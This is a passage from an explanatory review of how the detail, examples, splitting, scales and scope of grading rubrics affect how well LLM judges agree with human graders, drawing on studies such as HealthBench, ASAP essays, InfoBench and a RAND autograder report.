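In one set, ASAP 2.0, each essay has a single overall score from 1 to 6. The short prompt gave only the scale, and adding the full rubric raised kappa for all five judges. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 0.117 to 0.299. The other two sets, ELLIPSE and DREsS, have separate scores for qualities such as grammar and organization, and the short prompt named those qualities. Adding the descriptions lowered kappa in seven of the ten combinations of judge and dataset. For cohesion in ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B's kappa fell from 0.566 to 0.412.

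On ASAP, Llama 3.1 70B scored essays 0.39 points too low on average when given only the scale, and matched the human score exactly 17.4% of the time. With the full rubric, it scored them 0.05 points too low and matched 47.1% of the time. Score descriptions define where each score begins, so their main benefit may be to correct a judge's strictness, which Pearson's correlation ignores. Murugadoss and colleagues and Yamauchi and colleagues both measured agreement by correlation, so they may have missed part of the descriptions' effect. Descriptions can also make a judge stricter, as they did on cohesion, where Llama went from scoring 0.12 points too low to 0.55 too low.

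Researchers have run only partial versions of this test on judges from 2026. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. He measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed the criteria and score levels but kept the official answer, so the criteria had not measurably improved it. When he removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

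Most of Lin's exam questions have an answer that a judge can check against, while the open-ended tasks in BiGGen Bench often don't. This may explain why Lin's result looks like the opposite of the one on BiGGen Bench, where criteria mattered more than reference answers. Judges still agreed on the mathematics question, which they can solve themselves, when they weren't given the official answer. The larger problem is that no human marker graded the answers in Lin's study, so his figures show only whether judges agree with one another.

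*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that two models from different developers agreed fairly well on how serious an error in a clinical note was (κ = 0.662) when they had a written rubric with definitions, examples and a decision procedure. Without the rubric, two models from the same family agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (κ = 0.177). The two figures come from different pairs of models, but the rubric probably explains most of the difference, because the gap is large and models from the same family would normally agree more.

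Newer judges may make better use of the descriptions they are given. Kim and colleagues also ran their test, in which they reversed the numbers attached to score descriptions, on BiGGen Bench. After allowing for normal variation between runs, the reversal lowered GPT-4o mini's agreement with its own scores by 24 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's by only 4 and GPT-5 mini's by only 1. A judge that relies more on the numbers than on the descriptions can't gain much from better descriptions, so the experiments on 2024 models may understate how much detail would raise agreement now. I'm not confident in this, though, because agreement fell by 12 points for Gemma-4-31B, which is also recent.

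### Does a shared meaning explain the difference?

How much the judge can infer from a criterion's name may explain many of these results. If a word such as "fluency" already means the same thing to the judge as to the people grading, a description only repeats what the judge would have done anyway. If the standard is unusual, or one author made it up, a description gives the judge a lot of information that it couldn't get from the name.

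In the Microsoft experiment, neither the name nor the description of fluency made any difference. "Logicality", by contrast, has an unusual meaning in TheNextChapter. It means that nothing absurd happens in the story, whereas most people would take the word to be about sound reasoning. That dataset gained more from the full rubric than any other.

BiGGen Bench also fits this pattern. According to *SPRI* (2025), it has a separate handwritten rubric for each question, and the people who graded the responses used those same rubrics. The rubrics gave them details that the name of a criterion could not have conveyed. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) likewise found that Qwen judges were best at telling good medical answers from bad ones when they had criteria written for the particular question.

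A description of the scoring helps with essays because knowing roughly what a good essay is doesn't let anyone guess where an examining board draws the line between a 3 and a 4. For TOEFL essays, a 78-word description was apparently enough.

If the explanation is right, detail should help only when it gives the judge new information about the graders' standard. Text that a model wrote without access to that standard should help much less. Two papers give some support for this. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics written by a language model didn't always beat short label names and often did worse than rubrics written by people. It tested a trained system for scoring short answers, however, rather than a prompted judge. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that rewriting rubrics without any human grades made judges agree more with one another but not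 with people.

Other results don't fit this explanation. Metacognition and insightfulness aren't everyday criteria, yet in the Microsoft experiment the full rubric lowered the correlation for both, from 0.436 to 0.330 and from 0.444 to 0.339 respectively. GPT-4 Turbo also got worse at judging groundedness. And if the explanation were right, describing a familiar quality would have no effect, but on the ELLIPSE and DREsS essays it usually lowered agreement.

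Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities at once interfere with one another. The descriptions may also have been incomplete. Rao and Callison-Burch argued that the ELLIPSE raters made allowances for learners in ways the rubric never mentions. If so, a judge that follows the written descriptions more closely will agree less with the raters, and it may agree more when given only a word like "cohesion".

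A "shared meaning" may also be shared within one group of people but not between groups. SummEval has two sets of human scores for the same 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers, and both groups had the same instructions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that Qwen2.5-32B's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', averaged over four qualities including fluency. Each crowdworker's scores correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers', so they weren't answering at random and seem to have had a standard of their own. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

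Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of grading, so the gap between the groups may not come entirely from how they understood the words. Still, "fluency" seems to have a shared meaning only among the experts. Larger models didn't improve agreement with the crowdworkers either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at about 0.05 or below.

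The explanation also came after the results, which makes it easy to call any criterion that gained from detail "unusual". For example, the full rubric raised agreement with people on Roscoe, even though Roscoe includes criteria such as "missing step", whose meaning seems clear. Murugadoss and colleagues attribute the gain to the difficulty of the task, which is at least as good an explanation.

To separate the two, researchers would have to measure how widely people share a meaning before testing any judge, for example by asking untrained people to grade from the name alone and checking how closely they match trained raters. The same judge could then grade the same texts under an ordinary definition of "concise" and an eccentric one, with the name alone and with the full description. If shared meaning is what matters, the description should raise agreement much more for the eccentric definition,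 even though the texts are no harder. The person who wrote the definition would have to provide the human grades. In the experiments above, those grades came from raters and examiners, or there were none, so the effect of detail on agreement with an author's private standard remains unmeasured, though it should be largest there.

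## Which kinds of detail help, and which do harm?

An author can add detail to a criterion by attaching graded examples, explaining where the texts came from, dividing the criterion into parts, or asking a language model to expand the wording. These edits have different effects, which is one reason comparisons of short and long rubrics give such mixed results.

### Examples and background

Huynh and colleagues tested several rubric edits on the same texts. Most of the texts were school students' essays on three topics from ASAP, a public collection. People had given each essay an overall score, and other people had scored its separate qualities, such as organization and word choice. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. Only the judges received the edited rubrics, so the experiment tests whether new wording helps a judge reproduce the grades people gave under the old wording.

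The judges scored the separate qualities in three ways:

- **Together:** all the qualities in one request.
- **Apart:** one request for each quality.
- **Apart, with examples:** the same, plus three graded essays (high, medium and low) and some background from the raters' instructions, such as the advice to score an unfinished essay on what the student did complete.

The table shows Kendall's tau with people's scores, averaged over the four or five qualities for each topic.

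| Judge | Essays | Together | Apart | Apart, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Opinion | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o | Response to a story | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o | Response to an excerpt | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Opinion | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Response to a story | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Response to an excerpt | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

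Examples and background raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 qualities. Compared with separate requests alone, the largest gain was for conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation) in the opinion essays, where tau rose from 0.362 to 0.472. Word choice gained almost as much, from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama gained little, and its agreement fell significantly on three qualities of the opinion essays (for word choice, from 0.547 to 0.507). Since the examples and background always appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

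With the additions, GPT-4o performed almost exactly as Llama had without them on all three topics. Perhaps Llama had already learned something about how people score these essays, which have been public since 2012, but the study doesn't test this.

The rubrics for overall scores came with 10 to 18 graded essays, which Huynh and colleagues cut to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the opinion essays but hardly changed on the other two topics. Llama's hardly changed on any of the three. Both judges did significantly better with fewer examples on only one topic, where the examples had no explanations of their scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may help more than the scores do.

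The second set of texts was responses to instructions from the InfoBench benchmark. Three experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and also answered a list of yes/no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. Three examples raised agreement on the overall score from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, though neither gain was statistically significant. On the yes/no questions, examples made almost no difference to GPT-4o's agreement and slightly lowered Llama's. The examples covered different questions from the ones the judge had to answer, so they could show it how strict to be in general but not what a particular question meant.

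Examples inside a criterion avoid that problem. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, then used them to grade long reports by AI research agents. Adding a few short examples in brackets after each criterion raised macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.036. The gains were small but appeared for all three agents and on both scales the study used. The judge was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its scores elsewhere in the paper match these exactly.

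Graded examples seem to help most where a judge does badly without them. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five models from 2024 the rubrics that people had used on four datasets, with and without graded examples. The examples raised the average Spearman correlation with people by 0.08 on AI assistants' replies and by 0.07 on biomedical summaries. On casual dialogue, the average was already about 0.8 and did not change. The individual figures are noisy because each dataset supplied only 50 texts, and the correlation fell in six of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset.

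Whether people agreed with one another mattered more than any of these edits. GPT-4o's tau with the three InfoBench experts was 0.792 when all three gave a response the same overall score, 0.559 when two agreed, and 0.220 when all three differed. The pattern was weaker for essays and disappeared on the opinion essays.

### One request or several?

When a judge scores several qualities in one request, it generates each score from text that includes the earlier scores, so a low first score can lower the rest. Psychologists have documented a similar tendency in people, called the halo effect, for a century.

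The essay results fit this account, though the effect is small. Averaged over both judges and all three topics, separate requests barely changed agreement on the first quality on the list (−0.004) and raised agreement on the later ones by about 0.02.

The effect was large on the InfoBench questions. GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 when it answered all the questions about a response in one request and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama's figures were almost the same (0.166 and 0.445). In a single request, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes". They also agreed with each other much less, with a tau of 0.193 in one request and 0.674 in separate ones.

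Newer judges may not need separate requests for short texts. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of responses in seven languages on qualities such as relevance and truthfulness. Using separate requests made little difference on average, but it lowered macro F1 for all twelve judges when they had to explain each verdict before giving it.

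Peng and colleagues' judges did worse with several criteria in one request, but the coding records they graded were enormous, while the responses in PRIMEAPE averaged a couple of hundred words. It seems plausible that a judge can apply five criteria at once to a short text but not to a very long one. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three LLM judges with the criteria together and separately, on mostly short texts, and their main conclusions didn't change.

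Human raters show halo too, so it is not purely a judge's error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 judges with human raters on two sets of essays, using a correlation measure on which 0 means no halo. On one set, the judges' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the humans' values were 0.53 and 0.59. If a rater's good opinion of an essay's ideas raises its grammar score, a judge that grades grammar independently will agree with that rater less, even if the judge's grammar scores are better.

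### Putting the parts back together

Separate scores are enough for an author who wants to know what is wrong with a text. Getting a single grade requires combining them, and combining them with a bad rule can produce a wrong grade even when each score is correct.

Suppose a teacher scores two essays that students wrote against the clock:

| | Ideas | Organization | Spelling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
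| Essay A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Essay B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |

The teacher thinks A is clearly the better essay, because ideas matter most to her and she expects spelling mistakes in a rushed first draft. Suppose a judge gives the same six scores she did. If the parts count equally, B wins. Another common rule, Pareto dominance, ranks one text above another only if it is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. Under this rule neither essay wins, since A has better ideas and B has better spelling. Neither rule recovers the teacher's preference, even though the judge agrees with her on every part.

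Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would recover it, giving A 4.4 and B 3.5. But the teacher would have to know her weights, and she may never have thought about essays that way.

A one-point scoring error can also remove Pareto dominance. If B's spelling score were 2, A would dominate B, but a judge that scored A's organization one point too low would again leave the two unranked.

Huynh and colleagues combined the scores for the parts using Pareto dominance for the essays and the share of "yes" answers for InfoBench. The next table compares two ways of predicting people's overall scores: the judge gives an overall score itself, or it scores the parts in separate requests and the rule combines them. The judge had three graded examples in both cases.

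| Texts | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, overall | Llama, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Responses to a story | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Responses to an excerpt | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| InfoBench responses | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Splitting greatly reduced agreement with people on InfoBench but not on most of the essays. The main reason is probably the rule for combining the yes/no answers. When Huynh and colleagues applied the same rule to the experts' answers, tau with the experts' own overall scores was only 0.53 to 0.55, so a judge that answered every question exactly as the experts did would have done no better. The rule takes the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial requirement as much weight as the main point of the instruction, and the experts evidently didn't weight them equally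 in their overall scores.

Llama's loss on the opinion essays may have a similar cause. The people who gave overall scores had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar, but the list of separate qualities included both. But GPT-4o used the same list without a similar loss, so this can't fully explain Llama's result.

The paper highlights a different comparison on InfoBench, between GPT-4o's 0.536 for an overall score and its 0.167 for yes/no answers in a single request. Most of that gap comes from the single request, since separate requests raised the yes/no figure to 0.464. The remaining gap, between 0.464 and 0.536, is less informative than it looks. According to the paper's notes, the yes/no figures compare individual answers, before any rule combines them. The judge's answers are probabilities, which rarely tie, while people's are only "yes" or "no", so tau can't reach 1. If people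 say "yes" 80% of the time, the highest possible value is about 0.57. The gap between 0.167 and 0.464 doesn't have this problem, because both figures compare yes/no answers.

RAND's researchers tested splitting alongside other ways of elaborating a rubric. In their 2026 report, Dev and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the experts' rubric as written, in one request.
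- **List of items:** the judge checks each item on the experts' list in a separate request, and the items add up to the score.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model divides the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software picks the weights that work best on 85 artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the judge, observable rules and difficult cases.
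- **DSPy optimization:** a program of that name tries variations of the prompt and keeps whatever works best on artificial examples.

The table shows the average distance between a judge's score and the experts', as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over five judges: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full and mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The "split" column gives results for decomposition in the first two rows and for the list of items in the last two.

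| Texts | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology answers | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

In the title *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, "simpler" describes the procedure rather than the rubrics, which could mislead someone deciding how much to write. The winning rubrics were the experts' own, with a description of every score, and some were long. The headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker judges rather than to the other four methods.

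Splitting helped only with the biology answers. Experts had a separate list of up to 22 items for each biology question, so adding up the items is a sensible way to score the answers. The smaller models benefited. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. With 48 answers, these differences are uncertain, but they make sense if smaller models have trouble checking many items at once.

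Decomposition did worst relative to the original rubric on responses to harmful requests. The human score for these responses is how many of the three raters thought the model had done what the user asked. That is close to a single yes/no question, and dividing it into nine weighted parts gives the judge nine chances to give partial credit for something else.

### Detail that a model writes

Metaprompting barely changed the error on essays but nearly quadrupled it on responses to harmful requests, where four of the five judges had almost the same error (0.436 or 0.437). With DSPy, four judges had an error of exactly 0.188 on the DNA task. Different models rarely have such similar errors, so the new prompts most likely pushed them all towards giving nearly every text the same score. An author could spot this by looking at a list of the scores. Dev and colleagues think that DSPy fitted its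 prompts too closely to the artificial examples.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar drop with much stronger judges. When they had a language model add qualifications and examples to the experts' criteria, macro F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.22, even though examples from the experts had raised agreement. They attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis. For example, a model might expand an expert's criterion "mentions side effects" to "mentions common side effects, how often they occur and how to manage them". A report that only mentions nausea would pass the first version and fail the second, so a judge could apply the longer criterion perfectly and still disagree with the expert.

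Models evidently have little trouble naming sensible criteria when they write a rubric from scratch. Siro and colleagues asked five models to invent criteria for four kinds of text. The models proposed five to eight criteria each, and in most cases the majority corresponded to criteria that people had written.

Judges may also be unable to apply the criteria consistently. Siro and colleagues had all five models grade dialogue with criteria from Llama 3.3 70B, and measured agreement between the judges with an intraclass correlation. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for human-written criteria. With criteria from GPT-4o, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. On biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 whichever model had written the criteria, but the human-written criteria did little better (0.10 to 0.31). The judges probably lacked the knowledge to grade those summaries,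 which no rubric would have supplied.

These figures don't show whether model-written criteria bring judges closer to people, because the study gives correlations with human scores only for the human-written criteria. High agreement among judges doesn't show it either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* found that a model's clarifications could make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

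### Scales and labels

Sharma and colleagues also compared a three-level scale, on which a report could satisfy, partially satisfy or not satisfy a criterion, with a two-level scale that had no partial option. All three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a macro F1 between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

Much of the improvement of almost 20 points with yes/no grading comes simply from having fewer labels. The researchers produced the two-level grades by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". If a person chose "not satisfied" and the judge chose "partially satisfied", this conversion turned their disagreement into agreement without either one regrading the text. Random guessing would also score about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two. Two levels are still a reasonable choice if the author only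 needs to know whether a text passes, but this experiment doesn't show that judges make better decisions when they have fewer options.

Agreement does not consistently improve as numerical scales get shorter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the students and the LLMs was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, though the best scale depended on the type of text. Everyone could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as the others did. Differences in strictness lower the agreement score, so the 0–10 result may simply reflect students and LLMs using the middle of that scale differently.

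How a rubric is presented can change scores even when the standard stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores shifted with the order and labels of the score descriptions. It recommends listing the highest score first, or using letters or Roman numerals as labels, and including a reference answer that deserves full marks.

### Can wording decide the verdict?

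If small changes in presentation can move scores, the wording of a criterion might also push a judge towards "pass" or "fail" independently of the text it is grading. Bagaria and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria without the answers. On HealthBench its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing without the criteria. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

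This shows that the wording predicts the verdict, but not that it causes it. A demanding criterion tends to be longer, and most answers fail it whoever is grading. "Names a suitable drug and the correct starting dose" is harder to satisfy than "recommends seeing a doctor", and a classifier can learn that pattern even if the judge is unbiased. The answers came from small models, which would fail many of the demanding criteria. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be one way to check. If it predicted those equally well, the difficulty of the criteria would be enough to explain the result.

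Reversing the criteria didn't settle the question either, because the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, may have been too weak to grade the answers.

The table below lists the main edits and how each affected agreement with people.

| Edit | Effect | Study | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three graded essays and background | Average tau rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for GPT-4o; no gain for Llama | Huynh and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B |
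| Add short examples inside each criterion | Macro F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.04 | Sharma and colleagues | Probably Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Add sample outputs with scores | Average correlation rose by 0.00 to 0.08, depending on the dataset | Siro and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B |
| Send each criterion separately | Tau rose by about 0.3 on yes/no questions and by no more than about 0.04 on any set of essays, averaged over the qualities | Huynh and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B |
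| Send each criterion separately | Little change; worse when judges had to explain their verdicts | Mikhailov and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Check an expert's list one item at a time | Error fell on biology answers and rose on the DNA task | Dev and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Divide a rubric into weighted parts | Error rose slightly on essays and doubled on responses to harmful requests | Dev and colleagues | The same five |
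| Have a model rewrite the rubric | Error barely changed on essays and nearly quadrupled on responses to harmful requests | Dev and colleagues | The same five |
| Have a model expand each criterion | Macro F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.22 | Sharma and colleagues | Probably Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Merge "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" | Macro F1 rose by almost 0.2, much of it arithmetic | Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
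| Use a 0–5 scale instead of 0–10 | Agreement rose overall, but the best scale varied by type of text | Li and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 |

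## When is a criterion too general, and when is it too specific?

Besides choosing the wording of a criterion, an author has to decide which texts it applies to. That range of texts is the criterion's scope. Scope is easy to confuse with precision, since a criterion for a single case usually contains more detail, but an author can change one without changing the other. Suppose someone is writing criteria for a medical chatbot, and one of its users has chest pain that is spreading down the left arm:

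| | Applies to every question | Applies only to the chest-pain question |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "The answer is complete." | "The answer deals properly with the chest pain." |
| Precise | "The answer has fewer than 200 words." | "The answer begins by telling the user to call an ambulance." |

The word limit is unambiguous even though it applies to every answer, whereas "deals properly" applies to one question but leaves the judge to decide what counts as proper.

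Evaluation software such as Ragas' *Rubric-Based Evaluation* lets users apply one rubric to a whole dataset or a separate rubric to each example. Criteria for one kind of text fall between these extremes. *RUBICON* (2024), a method for grading conversations with an AI debugging assistant, produces criteria such as "provides a code snippet as a solution". This criterion suits a debugging assistant but not a medical chatbot. A criterion for both would have to be more general, such as "provides a solution with an example".

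### How "complete" comes to mean two things

A chatbot tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance now and not to drive. Another user asks how to lower their cholesterol through diet, and the chatbot tells them to eat less butter. Both answers are one sentence long. The author considers the ambulance answer complete because reading anything more would delay the call. The butter answer is incomplete because butter is a small part of most people's diet.

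The criterion "The answer is complete" gives the judge none of this reasoning. The table compares the author's verdicts with those from two other standards that the judge might use:

| Standard for "complete" | Ambulance answer | Butter answer |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the user something useful to do | Pass | Pass |
| Covers the likely causes and the main options | Fail | Fail |

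A judge that applies either of the other standards consistently gets one verdict wrong. To match the author, it has to be lenient about emergencies and demanding about diets. It may well do that, but the prompt doesn't rule out the opposite. If most of its training text about chest pain discusses causes at length, and most diet tips in that text are one line long, it could fail the ambulance answer and pass the butter one.

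A definition such as "contains everything the user needs" would leave the same gap. The author has to state how the cases differ, for example by writing "In an emergency, a complete answer gives the most urgent step and may stop there. For any other question, it covers at least three things the user could do." This definition is much more precise and still applies to every question.

In *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025), using a generic rubric to grade students' Java code reduced agreement with human markers most when the questions varied. The study combined the grades of several LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 150 solutions to 25 practice problems, the Pearson correlation with human marks was 0.562 with a generic rubric and 0.825 with a rubric for each problem. On 80 students' answers to a single exam question, the correlations were almost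 the same, at 0.904 with the generic rubric and 0.900 with the specific one.

This would be expected if judges make up a standard for each question. In the exam, the made-up standard applied to all 80 students alike, so its strictness wouldn't affect the correlation. Across 25 problems, the judges could be strict on some and lenient on others, which would affect it. Pathak and colleagues' explanation is that the judges also saw a model solution, which most of the exam answers resembled. Both explanations could be true. The gain on the practice problems is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the human graders had used the same problem-specific rubrics, and because an extra step matched each student's code to one of the rubric's solutions before the judges graded it.

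### How HealthBench combines shared and case-specific criteria

HealthBench has both general and specific criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for mistakes. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

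Most of these criteria each apply to only one conversation. In one such conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 7 points for telling her that if the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. It loses 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on herself. A general list of criteria for medical answers would not include either requirement.

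HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) counts 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion that awards points.

To check LLM judges, researchers compare them with 60,896 judgments by HealthBench's physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, all of those judgments concern the 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 therefore measures how well it applies those 34, and it may apply the thousands of conversation-specific criteria better or worse. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Gemma-4-31B was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but a stricter one on the shared criteria, so adding a constant to Gemma's scores couldn't make the two judges comparable.

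*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, provides better evidence on case-specific criteria. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1's average kappa with two experts was 0.605, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.802, well above its score on HealthBench's shared criteria. Case-specific wording may partly explain the gap, but the subject matter and the graded answers also differed.

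### Three scopes on the same questions

Dhole and Agichtein used HealthBench to compare scopes directly. Several judges from the Qwen family, of different sizes, had to prefer a good answer to a bad one under four conditions:

| Scope | What the judge received |
|---|---|
| No criteria | A request for a single score |
| Whole dataset | Five criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following |
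| Cluster | 37 criteria, each shared by many questions |
| Single question | The criteria that physicians had written for that question |

HealthBench's creators supplied the criteria at all three levels. The 37 cluster criteria are counted separately from the 34 consensus criteria. The judge checked each answer against one criterion at a time and added up the points.

The judges were consistently most accurate with the criteria for a single question, and they did better with the cluster criteria than with none. With the broader criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced many ties.

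Some of those ties probably occur because so few scores are possible. Five equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only six scores, so two answers of different quality can easily get the same one. Eleven criteria with different weights allow many more. An author could get some of this benefit by adding extra general criteria, without writing any for particular cases.

The way the researchers made the bad answers also favoured specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering the question while trying to meet criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. For example, it might answer a question about chest pain while trying to meet criteria about sleep or vaccinations. The answer could be accurate and clear, and so meet general criteria, but it would miss most of what the physicians wanted for chest pain. Comparing two answers that both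 stick to the question would be a harder test, and specific criteria might have a smaller advantage there.

Still, the result matches *SPRI*'s report that BiGGen Bench's question-specific rubrics made judges more accurate than general or domain-wide criteria did.

### Criteria that restate one answer

Suppose the person setting the chatbot's criteria likes the ambulance answer and writes, "A complete answer tells the user to call an ambulance." This criterion correctly grades answers to the chest-pain question but fails every good answer about diet. Its wording is precise, but it applies a requirement from one case to all of them.

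An overly specific criterion is harder to notice when the cases look alike. A help-desk manager might write "The reply says that the refund will arrive on Friday" after reading one customer's message. If the next customer's refund arrives on Monday, that criterion fails a correct reply and passes a wrong one. "The reply gives the arrival date in the customer's record" works for both customers, if the judge can see the record. Testing the first criterion on the original message won't reveal the problem, so criteria need to be tested on examples that weren't used to write them.

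A criterion can also be too narrow for the case it was written for, if that case has more than one right answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria rigid. One sign is that the criterion requires a particular tool or method when others would work. For example, a rubric for writing Python code that reads a spreadsheet file shouldn't require one particular library.

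One way to keep a criterion from being too specific is to list alternative solutions. In a problem used by Pathak and colleagues, students had to check whether two words contain the same letters. The rubric lists three solutions: keep one running count of the letters, count each word's letters separately, or sort both words and compare them. If it listed only the running count, a student who sorted the words would lose marks for a correct program. Even the longer list doesn't cover methods its author never thought of. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, takes a simpler approach and makes criteria tied to specific examples optional unless the prompt explicitly asks for those examples.

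Efforts to remove vagueness might make over-constrained rubrics more common. *C2* (2026) trained a small model to write rubrics and compared 80 of them with 80 the model wrote before training. Ambiguous rubrics fell from 27 to 4, while over-constrained ones rose from 10 to 15. With samples this small, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall is too large to be.

### What case-specific criteria cost

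Someone has to write specific criteria for each question. Sharma and colleagues' experts wrote about 26 per research question, LifeSearch averages 19.8 per task, and ClinConsensus has 30 for each of its 2,500 cases, or 75,000 in all. The writer also needs to know the questions in advance. That is fine for a benchmark, but a help desk that wants to check today's replies can't wait for an expert to write 20 criteria for each one.

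A language model can write criteria much faster. When Dhole and Agichtein asked Qwen3-14B for criteria on the labour question, most were sensible but generic, such as requiring the answer to list "specific red flags" and acknowledge uncertainty. None covered the advice about the umbilical cord.

The model's criteria also had a more basic flaw. Read literally, five of the ten subtract points for something a good answer should do, such as −5 for "avoids suggesting any home management". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero.

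The same flaw probably explains why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's criteria but 0.366 under the physicians' own. When the model was given 20 randomly chosen physician rubrics before writing its criteria, the average rose to 0.397. The rank correlation between scores under the model's criteria and scores under the physicians' rose only from 0.426 to 0.466, so the model's criteria still had other problems.

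Scores from different rubrics are also hard to compare. Suppose a physician writes a 6-point criterion that asks for at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points. If another physician had written a 2-point criterion for each sign, the same answer would get 2.

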